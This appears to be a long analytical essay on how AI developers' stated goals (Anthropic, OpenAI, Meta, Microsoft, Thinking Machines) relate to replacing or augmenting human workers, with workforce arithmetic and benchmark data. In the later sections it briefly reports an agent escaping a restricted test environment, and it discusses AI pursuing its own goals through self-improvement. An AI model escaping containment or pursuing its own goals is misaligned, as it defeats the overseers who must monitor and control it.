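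Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and had to describe Macrohard soberly when it prepared to sell shares to the public that May. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) quotes the filing, which describes the project as being in the "very early stages". SpaceX and Tesla had not agreed on financial terms, who would own the technology or how long they would work together. One passage of the filing describes Macrohard as a platform for "augmenting human operation of computers", but the glossary says it is meant to create "a fully AI-operated software company".

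The second version could put people out of work without any employer choosing AI over its staff. If a software company with no employees sold accounting programs at a tenth of the usual price, its competitors might have to shrink or close, even if they wanted to keep everyone. Amodei raises a similar possibility for the whole economy, with start-ups that need few workers replacing large firms that are slow to adopt AI. The third premise of the argument about replacement, that firms will use AI systems instead of people, would therefore hold even if only new firms did so.

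Musk's company has so far released something much closer to an employee. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), published in August under the company's new name, advertises "AI teammates you can give real work to". Each bot can use a computer in the cloud, sign in to a customer's existing programs and ask for approval when needed. Users can set up a "chief of staff" bot to manage the others. SpaceXAI's main selling point is the same as Aschenbrenner's, that anyone can simply message a bot, whereas other tools may require customers to build workflows first.

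The company's own staff give a more mixed picture in the same announcement. One employee checked on the bots every 15 minutes at first. Another showed a bot a sales task once, now lets it run without reviewing the results, and feels two to three times more efficient. These accounts are advertising, so they aren't much evidence of how well the bots work, but they show that the bots need some training and supervision, as a recruit would. The launch version was a beta for subscribers to a few premium plans, including one for teams, and enterprise customers had to join a waiting list. It was too early to tell whether the bots would fit into large firms as easily as into the one that made them.

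In December 2026 Musk demonstrated "Groktimus", which combines Grok with Tesla's technology for self-driving cars and robots. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026), a report in a South Korean technology newspaper, describes it playing the video game Diablo IV in real time, using only what was on the screen. Groktimus is close to the design Musk had announced for Macrohard, though it is unclear whether they are the same project. Playing a fast game requires quick control of a computer, but it is much less demanding than running a software company.

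### Powerful AI, property by property

Amodei defined "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, listing six properties that he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition word for word in January 2026.

1. **Intelligence.** The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
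2. **Interfaces.** It has everything a person working remotely has, including text, sound, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. With these it can order materials, direct experiments and take or give instructions, and it does all of this better than the most capable people in the world.
3. **Autonomy.** It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and do them "in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary".
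4. **No body of its own.** It exists only on computers, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through them, and could in theory design new ones for itself.
5. **Numbers and speed.** The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. **Teamwork.** The copies can work on separate tasks or together, and some groups of them might have extra training for particular kinds of work.

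This is a much higher standard than the one in OpenAI's charter. An AI system could meet the charter's definition by being somewhat better than ordinary workers at most jobs. To meet Amodei's, it would have to beat the best people in the world at anything they can do through a computer. He doesn't mention economic value, but the second property covers every kind of remote work, from bookkeeping to running a company.

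The comparison with a smart employee describes how the model works with people. Somebody gives an employee a task, answers questions about it and receives the result. That leaves people at least one role, deciding what needs doing. But the second property also includes giving directions to humans, so the "employee" could equally be in charge. A biologist might ask the model to find a treatment for a disease, and the model might then tell fifty laboratory technicians what to do each morning.

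The first four properties could describe one extraordinary remote worker. Only the fifth and sixth make the AI comparable to a country, and they also depend most on how many chips a company has. If a company had a model with the first four properties but could run only a hundred copies, it would have the equivalent of a very good research department. That department might win several Nobel Prizes, but it would hardly affect the number of jobs in the economy.

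### How many workers are in the country?

Amodei's definition gives ranges rather than totals, but even the low end is large. Take one million copies, each working at 10 times human speed. Software doesn't sleep, so each copy runs 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works 40:

*1,000,000 × 10 × (168 ÷ 40) = 42 million full-time workers*

That is about a quarter of the number of people employed in the United States. Amodei asks readers to imagine a similar number of geniuses, 50 million, who would take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. If 50 million is the number of copies, they would do the work of 500 million people working the same hours, or 2.1 billion if they never stopped. If it already accounts for their speed and hours, they would do the work of only 50 million, so readers can't tell how large a workforce he has in mind to within a factor of about 40.

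The result also changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|
| One million copies, 10 times human speed, all week | 42 million |
| The same, at 100 times human speed | 420 million |
| Half of the chips are busy training the next model | 21 million |
| The copies can work only during office hours | 10 million |
| Half of a person's time on each task is waiting, which AI can't shorten | 7.6 million |

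The last row can be explained with a hypothetical research project that takes a person 100 days, 50 spent thinking and writing and 50 waiting for cells to grow. A copy working at 10 times human speed would finish the thinking and writing in 5 days, but the cells would still take 50. The project would therefore take 55 days, making the copy only about 1.8 times as fast as the person. Amodei acknowledges that the physical world or other software may slow the model down in this way.

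A waiting copy uses hardly any computing power, though, so the company can run another copy on the same chips. With enough other projects, the country could still do nearly as much in total as 42 million people, but it couldn't finish any one project much sooner. The figure is therefore a better guide to how much routine office work AI could take over, since there are always more invoices to process, than to how quickly AI could cure a disease.

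The calculation also assumes that nobody has to supervise the AI. If every 40 hours' worth of AI work needed one hour of a person's attention, 42 million AI workers would keep about a million people busy full time. If checking took a little over a quarter of the time, as it did for GDPval's experts, the country would need more than 11 million people to check the work of AI that is supposed to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

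Finally, a million copies of one model are less varied than a million people. If the model misunderstands a tax rule, every copy is likely to misunderstand it, and asking a thousand of them for a second opinion won't help much. Training groups of copies differently might reduce this problem, but they would still share most of what they had learned. In research, millions of similar minds working on the same question would probably duplicate much of each other's work. Amodei seems to expect diminishing returns of this kind. He predicts that the country of geniuses would produce a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade. That is a tenfold acceleration, although the country would multiply the number of Nobel-level minds by far more than ten.

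### What Amodei expects to happen to jobs

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), as quoted in a post on societas.online, Amodei was fairly optimistic about work in the short term. He argued that as long as AI was better at only 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent would make people "highly leveraged" and raise their pay. He also thought comparative advantage would keep people relevant and might even "level the playing field" between them. But he doubted this would last, because AI might eventually become so capable and cheap that people would no longer have that 10 percent to do.

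Amodei was less worried about whether life would have meaning. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), a blogger's response to his essay, quotes his view that tasks aren't meaningless "simply because an AI could do them better". He argued that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. The blogger had never been very worried about AI taking people's work, believing that some tasks would always suit humans best. Amodei disagrees, writing in 2026 that "in the end AI will be able to do everything".

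Amodei's best-known statement about jobs is his 2025 warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Some people took this to mean that AI was already displacing those jobs, which Amodei says he thought unlikely. Others accused him of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he replies that he knows the amount isn't fixed. About 250 years ago, 90 percent of Americans lived on farms, and their descendants found work in factories and then in offices. He thinks that AI could turn out the same way, but would "bet pretty strongly against it".

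One of his reasons is the speed of AI progress. Within about two years, AI went from struggling to complete a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, and people can't retrain at that pace. He says this would make the transition painful but wouldn't by itself stop the labour market from recovering.

The breadth of AI's abilities is a more serious problem, because it leaves displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into. Someone who can't get a first job in finance can normally try consulting or law, which need similar abilities. If AI takes over entry-level work in all three at once, that person has no similar field to turn to. AI would probably be good at newly invented jobs too, whereas a threshing machine could not do factory work. Amodei therefore calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans". This is a clear statement from the head of an AI company that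 the technology can stand in for people in general, rather than help them with particular tasks.

He also thinks that AI is matching lower levels of human ability first and then moving up. In programming, Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong, and he sees the same starting to happen in other office work. People with lower intellectual ability would lose out first, whatever their profession, and could become an "underclass" that is unemployed or very badly paid. This is in tension with his suggestion in 2024 that AI might level the playing field. But AI could first help weaker workers catch up, while they still have part of the job to do, and then displace them once it can do the whole job.

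But the ladder is probably too simple, because a model with GPT-5's mix of excellent mathematics and poor memory doesn't overtake workers in order from weakest to strongest. It may be better than an excellent analyst at modelling a company's debts but worse than a forgetful trainee at remembering what the client asked for last week.

The forecast is also hard to check. Amodei originally predicted that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, but elsewhere in the essay he describes the prediction as half of them "being disrupted". If a law firm keeps its junior lawyers but has them check AI's drafts instead of writing their own, it has disrupted their jobs without displacing anyone. The five years run until 2030, so the forecast could still prove right in either sense.

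Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one to two years away, but that firms would take longer to make use of it. He therefore expects it to arrive before most of the damage, and his proposals are meant for the time in between. He wants governments to collect much better data on where AI is displacing people, and employers to look for ways to reassign staff instead of laying them off. He suggests that very rich companies might eventually go on paying people who no longer produce anything of economic value. He also wants wealthy people to give more away, as Anthropic's founders have promised to do with 80 percent of their wealth, and governments to tax those who gain most from AI. He expects there to be plenty to tax because he thinks the economy could grow by 10 to 20 percent a year.

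In his view, all of these measures only "buy time". None is meant to keep most people in work permanently.

### Building what it warns about

Amodei expects powerful AI to be able to do most or all jobs and fears that it will leave many people without work. He also runs Anthropic, one of the companies closest to building it. If he is right, Anthropic is helping to cause the job losses he warns of, and it can't easily say, as other companies can, that it doesn't believe the forecast.

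A more cynical version of the charge is that the warnings are good for business. A company that tells the public AI will do half of all junior office work is also telling investors and employers what they could be buying. Amodei mentions that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year when it spoke openly about AI policy. He offers this as proof that frankness didn't hurt the company, but a cynic could equally cite it as a motive. That motive wouldn't be a reason to dismiss the warnings, since they could still be true.

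Amodei argues that Anthropic couldn't prevent powerful AI by refusing to build it. He thinks the basic recipe is so simple that if one company held back, others would get there "nearly as fast". Even if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue, and nobody has a way to make them stop. He would rather slow those states down with chip export controls. Democratic countries could then use some of their lead to build AI more carefully, under common rules for all their companies. He adds that Anthropic has pushed for this, and that American policymakers have mostly rejected it because there is so much money to be made.

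This is a reasonable answer to the argument that Anthropic should stop because AI is dangerous. If somebody is going to build the country of geniuses, it matters a lot whether they have checked its goals. It is a weaker answer to concerns about jobs. A safe and honest model that can do an accountant's work threatens the accountant's job just as much as a careless one, and perhaps more, since firms would trust it sooner. To help workers by taking part, Anthropic would have to sell AI differently from its competitors. Amodei thinks the company may be able to steer some customers away from cutting staff, but he concedes that any competitive AI company will also have to serve customers who want to cut costs.

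"Nearly as fast" also implies that powerful AI would arrive somewhat later without Anthropic. A six-month delay, for example, would be a tenth of the five years in which Amodei expects half of those jobs to disappear, and he judges his own proposals by whether they gain time. To make his full case, he would need to show that Anthropic's influence on policy, safety research and its customers helps workers more than the delay would. He may well be right, but he doesn't make that comparison in the essay.

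In his argument, the main reason for building AI that replaces people is competition rather than the definition of powerful AI. By his account, Anthropic would face much the same pressure if he had never written about a country of geniuses.

### An employee or a new population

The drop-in remote worker can be priced against the salary of whoever would otherwise do the job. A firm that pays a claims handler $60,000 a year would save $54,000 by using an agent that costs $6,000. The country of geniuses has no equivalent salary for comparison, because nobody currently employs one. Amodei introduced the idea in an essay about what AI could do for biology, neuroscience and economic development, and much of that is work that no one is doing because there are too few brilliant scientists. If a million copies of a model looked for treatments for rare diseases that no laboratory studies, they would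 replace nobody. They might even create jobs, since people would have to run the clinical trials and, until robots improve, do the physical lab work.

The same model would do both. A model that can direct a research programme through a computer can also process insurance claims, and the company that owns it will rent it to whoever pays. Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and the firms that build on their products taking in about $3 trillion a year, roughly what all the American workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn. Some of that money could come from new discoveries, but science alone seems unlikely to bring in that much, so a good part of it would probably come from work that people do now.

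Aschenbrenner argues that once an agent can do an AI researcher's job, a company will run many copies of it. He estimated that by about 2027 the available chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. When he wrote, a leading AI company had a few hundred. He expected the agents to work first on improving AI itself, and to solve the remaining obstacles to "fully automating everything".

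## Targets stated as helping people rather than replacing them

In June 2026, OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki rejected the future that Aschenbrenner had predicted two years earlier. They wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and called such a future unfulfilling and dangerous. By then, Meta and Microsoft had also announced goals they described as helping people, and the start-up Thinking Machines was training a model to work alongside its users. But any company can call its products helpful, so we can't tell from the wording alone whether its goal is different.

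### OpenAI's June 2026 plan

Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Electric machines took over chores like hauling water and washing clothes by hand, and light at night gave people more hours to use as they liked. They hope AI will likewise help people do things they care about, such as starting a small business or caring for an ageing parent. The comparison suits their case because most of those chores were unpaid, so few people lost paid work to the machines.

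They expect people's role to become more important as AI improves. People would set the direction, make trade-offs and bring taste, care and responsibility to the work. In the long term, a key role would be "deciding what is worth doing".

The plan has three main goals. One is the automated AI researcher, a goal OpenAI has since reworded to stress human supervision. Another is to speed up economic growth while sharing the gains widely. The last is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", which people could use however they chose. Altman and Pachocki don't explain what a personal AGI could do, or whether it would have to meet the charter's definition.

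Firms are also a large part of the plan. The Decoder connects the plan to DeployCo, a new OpenAI subsidiary that sends engineers into companies to build AI into their workflows.

### Whether the plan fits the charter

OpenAI's charter still defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That is compatible with the June plan, because people can direct work they are bad at. Someone who commissions a house decides how many bedrooms it has and how much to spend, even though the architect is far better at design. If AI did the architect's part in most kinds of work, it would meet the charter's definition and people would still choose the goals.

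But the client pays the architect. People who decide what is worth building spend money they already have, and making that decision isn't usually a job. OpenAI could therefore achieve both aims while most people lost their paid work.

A personal AGI wouldn't necessarily make up for the lost income. Suppose a bookkeeper charges 20 shops $300 a month each, or $72,000 a year. With a personal AGI, the bookkeeper could handle 200 shops, but every shopkeeper would have one too and could ask it to do the accounts. The bookkeeper could sell only what the shopkeepers couldn't get from their own AI, such as a signature that a bank will accept. Giving everyone AGI would prevent a few firms from keeping it to themselves, which matters a lot, but then nobody could earn a living just from having it.

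The plan also assumes that people can keep directing systems more capable than themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, calls this his biggest disagreement with the company. He thinks OpenAI imagines AI remaining a "mere tool" indefinitely, and he doesn't see how it could. Unlike a client, who can judge a house by living in it, someone who asks an AI system to plan their pension may never find out which trade-offs it made for them.

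OpenAI also allows for exceptions to its commitment to empowering people. In the company's April principles, Altman wrote that he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

### Meta's personal superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, drew a sharper contrast in his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work", leaving humanity to live on "a dole of its output". He named no company, though "all valuable work" resembles the wording of OpenAI's charter. He said Meta would instead give everyone a superintelligence that knew them well and helped them pursue their own goals, often through glasses that could see and hear what the wearer saw and heard.

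Zuckerberg added an economic argument in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He expects superintelligence to contribute mainly "invention, not automation". He argues that computing power will always be limited, so using it to automate existing jobs would be a waste if people can invent extremely valuable things with it. He predicts more employment over time, in a larger number of smaller companies. His examples of future work include one-person studios that design custom toys and "personal biologists" who work out treatments for individual patients.

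How well this protects jobs depends on the price of computing. Meta plans to offer free versions and auction extra capacity. An insurer that pays a claims handler $60,000 a year could bid almost that much for enough computing to do the job. To outbid the insurer, a toy designer would have to expect to earn more than $60,000 from the same capacity, and most designers probably wouldn't. A company developing a cancer drug could easily outbid the insurer. With enough bidders like that, computing would be too expensive to use on insurance claims, and the claims handler would keep the job.

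However, Meta is also trying to make computing plentiful. As computing gets cheaper, more routine jobs become worth automating, so Zuckerberg's argument gets weaker if Meta succeeds.

He also doesn't want people to direct all of the computing. He thinks that once AI can improve itself, developers will fall behind unless they let it use substantial capacity to do so. Meta would therefore allow some self-improvement while committing the "significant majority" of its capacity to people's goals. He accepts that an AI system improving itself would be pursuing its own goals, and he relies on people having enough AI of their own to keep it in check.

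As an employer, Meta has behaved more like the companies Zuckerberg criticises. It planned to hand much of its staff's work to agents, though it has partly abandoned that plan.

Some critics doubt that a personal agent would be good for people even if nobody lost a job to it. Zuckerberg described an agent that plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions as they bake. In *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes the MIT researcher Sherry Turkle, who asked what the AI was doing that "a loving father couldn't do". Turkle worries that people will delegate things that others savour. Definitions of AGI based on paid work do not capture this concern, because parents are not paid to bake with their children.

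Others point to Meta's finances. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* reports that the 6,542-word essay leaves out advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". An agent that knew someone's health, finances and family would be very valuable to advertisers. Zuckerberg's best answer is his promise of a fully private mode, in which even Meta couldn't see what the agent knew. If Meta builds it and people can verify that it works, it would address much of this objection.

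### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025, shortly after renegotiating a contract with OpenAI that had limited what Microsoft's AI division could build (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who heads the division, described a system for solving particular problems, with restrictions on its autonomy. He wrote that Microsoft would not design it "to beat all humans at all tasks", and that it would "support and grow human roles, not take them away".

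Microsoft's target is further from the charter than OpenAI's plan or Meta's, because a specialised system with little autonomy isn't "highly autonomous" and doesn't outperform people at most work. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the team would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and quotes Suleyman calling acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission".

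But Suleyman also imagines a series of these specialised superintelligences. A long enough series might cover most paid work, as MIRI's "Kludge AI" would.

Limiting an AI to one field also does little to protect the specialists in that field. Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, which got 85 percent of the New England Journal of Medicine's diagnostic case challenges right. He puts the best human doctors at about 20 percent and adds that they order many more expensive tests. He presents the system as extra support for clinicians, but a hospital that employs specialists mainly to solve difficult cases might decide it needs fewer of them. Limits on autonomy would protect doctors better, because someone else has to start treatment if the system isn't allowed to.

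MAI-DxO was not yet in clinical use when Suleyman wrote. He forecasts that AI will soon automate most white-collar tasks. Human roles can grow under that forecast only if people's jobs gain new tasks about as fast as AI takes over the old ones.

### A model trained to collaborate

In May 2026, Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* argued that people "increasingly get pushed out" of work that still needs them because AI products' interfaces have no room for them. An ordinary chatbot takes in nothing new while it writes a reply, and it waits while the user types. The company compares this to trying to settle a crucial disagreement by email.

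Every 200 milliseconds, its model takes in a slice of sound, video or text and produces a slice of output, so it can listen while it talks and interrupt when it detects the user writing a bug. A second model works in the background on anything that needs longer reasoning, and the first brings the results into the conversation at a suitable moment.

Thinking Machines trained its model for this ability and also measured it. The model took 0.40 seconds to respond, compared with 1.18 for the fastest setting of OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0. It scored 77.8 on a test of coping with interruptions and background speech, while the best competitor scored 54.3. On a test of intelligence and following instructions, it scored 43.4 percent, below the 48.5 percent of OpenAI's model at its strongest reasoning setting. The company also adapted a test in which the model counts aloud as somebody exercises, and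 the competing models stayed silent or gave wrong answers.

Thinking Machines also quotes a document that another developer published with a recent model. According to the document, some users found the model too slow to work with interactively, and its coding ability was more apparent when it ran by itself for a long time. If developers mostly train and test models on working alone, one would expect this, and a firm that kept a person involved would get less out of the model.

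Even so, a model that collaborates well can replace people. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* suggests using this model for customer-service calls, where awkward pauses have been a problem. It would collaborate with the caller and replace the employee who used to answer the phone. VentureBeat also suggests having it watch workers in factories and laboratories and speak up when they depart from a procedure, which most people wouldn't call collaboration.

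Thinking Machines calls the ability to work as an agent "essential" and wants to push it to the frontier. When it made the announcement, the company planned a closed preview and then a wider release later in 2026, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Built-in conversational interactivity*. The scores are therefore better evidence of what the company was trying to build than of how people would use it.

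### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. They want AI to "maximize human empowerment", which OpenAI gives as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

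OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text:

*perplexity = 1 ÷ typical probability the model gave to the word that actually came next*

If the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives the correct tokens is one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model, with a mean of one in four, has a perplexity of 4.

Perplexity is a poor measure of whether AI can do a job. Tools and supporting software helped GPT-4 do far better on METR's agent tasks, but they don't make a model better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would miss much of such a gain.

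The charter sets only a minimum capability for AGI, which is that it outperform people, and the proposal would add a maximum. This would change the stated goal but do little to protect jobs. An AI system doesn't have to be much smarter than a claims handler to process claims, and any limit on superintelligence would presumably allow such a system. The proposal is mainly about keeping control of AI, although the monitoring threshold would require some people to do the monitoring.

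Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. The writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Altman and Brockman argue that a cautious company will fall behind unless everyone follows the same rules. They add that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

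Competition doesn't explain the missing numbers. On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei admitted 14 days was much less than the 60 he had previously called for. The pause is better evidence than the proposal because Anthropic gave something up for it. The 14-day wait may be too short to matter much, but outsiders can tell whether Anthropic has kept to it.

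### Telling a new goal from new wording

A company that had actually changed its goal would probably train its models and measure their success differently, and sell products that depended more on their users. People outside the company can at least partly observe all three changes. The table uses them as criteria to assess what the four companies have published.

| | What it is building | How it judges success | Whether the product works without its user |
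|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents for long, complex tasks | Cost of a successful outcome | For hours, with questions and approvals |
| Meta | Personal agents, plus some self-improving AI | Largely by adoption | Around the clock, on the user's behalf |
| Microsoft | Specialised systems | Accuracy and cost compared with doctors | Not fully, if it keeps its limits on autonomy |
| Thinking Machines | Real-time interaction, plus background agents | Timing and responsiveness, as well as intelligence | The background agent can, but the interaction model needs someone to interact with |

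Thinking Machines has changed the most, because it trained a model from scratch for interaction and published scores for it. Microsoft's restrictions would be significant if Microsoft kept them in a product that customers wanted to run unattended. Zuckerberg argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, Meta will have solved the problem of aligning AI with their interests. That is a weak test from a social media company, because billions of people can use a product that isn't good for them.

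OpenAI's measure of success is the most revealing. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposes judging AI by "the cost of a successful outcome". Besides the price of the model, that cost covers delays, repeated attempts, mistakes and human supervision. Suppose a lawyer costs $100 an hour. A $1 model drafts a contract review that takes the lawyer 30 minutes to correct, and a $15 model drafts one that takes 6 minutes:

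*cheap model: $1 + $50 = $51*

*expensive model: $15 + $10 = $25*

The expensive model comes out well ahead on Friar's measure because it removes four-fifths of the lawyer's time. The measure counts the lawyer's time as a cost, whether it is spent fixing typing errors or on the judgement that Altman and Pachocki want people to keep exercising.

A company that scores itself this way has a reason to keep reducing human involvement, even if its leaders sincerely want people to stay in charge. But almost every useful tool saves its user time, and the lawyer may be delighted with that. Customers would also care about oversight costs whatever OpenAI measured.

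OpenAI's products are moving in that direction. Friar describes a shift from "asking" to "doing", and reports that agentic work through Codex, the company's coding agent, accounts for 99.8 percent of the text AI produces for OpenAI's staff each week. Agents write far more per request than chatbots do, so this figure doesn't mean that staff have stopped asking questions. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* advertises agents that take on many tasks people already do at work and "keep working even when you’re not". *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work for workplace automation* (Tarre, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI released in July, can carry on for hours while users check progress, answer questions, change direction and approve key actions.

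A product that works for a few hours without its user can still need that user. The June plan gives people the same role that ChatGPT Work leaves them, which is to direct and approve. The effect on jobs depends on how many people it takes to do the directing. The job at risk may also belong to someone other than the user, such as the call-centre worker when the user is a caller.

Political spending is another sign of a company's aims. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said an OpenAI policy document published that spring was a real improvement on earlier ones, with good ideas about auditing and incident reports. But he pointed out that OpenAI executives were also behind Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies the AI industry likes.

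OpenAI's best reply to its critics is in *The participation economy*, which argues that progress should be judged "by what people can accomplish and who benefits". It also calls on governments and companies to encourage AI that leads to new businesses and higher incomes for workers. Autonomous agents could meet this standard. For example, a furniture maker who has an agent do the accounts overnight may end up with a bigger business and more control over it.

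More than two million businesses use OpenAI's models. If the company regularly published how pay and staff numbers had changed at a representative sample of them, and adjusted its products when workers were worse off, the June plan would be hard to dismiss as a change of wording.

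## Whether stated targets shape what gets built

OpenAI's choice of words matters to workers only if it influences what the company builds.

So far, the argument that such targets commit developers to replacing people has had three premises. Splitting the middle one in two makes it easier to test, because a company could build exactly what it set out to build and still end up with something equally good for replacement and augmentation:

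1. The targets describe AI that does people's work without them.
2. Developers build towards their stated targets.
3. Systems built that way suit replacement better than augmentation.
4. Firms will use systems that suit replacement to replace people.

If all four are true, the targets commit development to replacing people. The fourth is about employers and customers, so the first three could be true without anyone losing a job.

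Four things could each commit a developer to replacing people in a different way: what its target means, the training and testing the target leads to, the contracts and promises that refer to it, and competition.

### What the targets mean

The leading developers define AGI by what AI can do, not by how people use it, so AI could meet any of their definitions without anyone losing a job.

The start-up Mechanize's target comes much closer to entailing replacement. In their April 2025 launch statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, its founders said they would sell simulated workplaces, tests and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) gives the aim as "full automation of all work". OpenAI could still say it had built AGI if people went on doing most paid work with AI's help, but Mechanize could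 hardly say that the economy was fully automated.

A definition can also mark the point at which a duty begins, even if nobody wants to reach that point. The definition of AGI partly serves this purpose in OpenAI's charter, where the company promises to stop competing with a safer project that is close to building AGI. OpenAI says it worries that the last stage of development could become a race with too little time for safety precautions.

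OpenAI says in its charter that it will try to build AGI itself, so its definition of AGI is both a threshold and a goal. The charter doesn't require OpenAI to be the builder, though, because OpenAI adds that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to bring about AGI that benefits everyone.

The first premise is true if it means that the targets describe AI that *could* do people's work without them. Any stronger version adds a claim about how people will use the AI, which is the fourth premise.

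### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) makes the best-known argument that the field's goals matter. He argues that thousands of researchers and entrepreneurs have made matching human intelligence their goal since Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, and that too much focus on it is dangerous. When AI copies what people can already do, employers can manage without them. Workers then lose bargaining power over pay and in politics, while the owners of the AI gain it. The trap is that people who have lost their power have no way to improve their position. When AI instead helps people do new things, they remain necessary and can insist on a share of the proceeds.

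Brynjolfsson offers a practical reason why researchers choose to copy people. Professors have to find projects for graduate students that are new, useful and achievable. A task people can already do is a safer choice than one that neither people nor machines have ever done, because it must be possible and is probably useful. He also thinks names played a part. Nilsson, whose employment test resembles the charter's definition, contrasted "strong AI" with "weak AI" that helps people. Brynjolfsson is not surprised that many of the brightest researchers preferred to work on strong AI.

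He illustrates the problem with this preference by imagining that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time. Machines would have herded the sheep, made the pots, repaired the carts and bled the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but much shorter and poorer lives than people have now, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, which also brought new work. By one estimate he cites, 60 percent of workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

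This is a good argument against aiming only to copy existing jobs. It is less persuasive against Amodei's "country of geniuses", which could invent new medicines rather than automate old treatments such as bloodletting. A developer with that target could agree with Brynjolfsson about the value of new goods and still want AI to do the inventing.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue against the goal more broadly in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describing six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. In one, the "goal lottery", incentives or luck lead a field to adopt a goal without the scientific or social merit to justify it. They give OpenAI's definition as one example because it reduces complicated questions about AI's purpose to economic value.

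They also write that the economic definition "helps guide the engineering decisions of OpenAI". This is almost exactly the second premise, but they offer little evidence for it. Just before that sentence they cite the reported $100 billion profit threshold, which is a term in a contract with Microsoft and doesn't show what OpenAI told its engineers to build.

Another of their traps makes the premise harder to believe. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that people use the term AGI as if they agreed on its meaning when they don't. If nobody knows what the goal is, it can't give engineers much direction. A vague goal might still attract money, though. The researchers point out that work on AGI relies on enormous amounts of computing, which only a few large companies can afford, and they would like the field to spread its resources over many specific goals. They may well be right, but this shows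 that the goal affects how much companies spend and on what scale, not that it favours replacing people over helping them.

They consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do. They reject this partly because people usually embrace AGI to have one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings". But that is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI already says in its charter that it wants to benefit all of humanity.

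### What developers test and train

If developers were building AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, one would expect tests of AI agents to cover most of that work. To check whether they do, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and had a language model match a sample of the tasks to the kinds of work listed in a US government database. Two people checked some of the matches by hand and agreed with the model about 90 percent of the time. The researchers then compared the number of tasks in each field with how many Americans work in it and how much they earn.

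The tasks were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, mostly programming, a field with 7.6 percent of American employment. Three other fields that also involve a lot of digital work got very little attention:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

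The benchmarks also focused heavily on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which make up only 3.1 and 2.4 percent of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They hardly tested dealing with other people, which almost every job requires.

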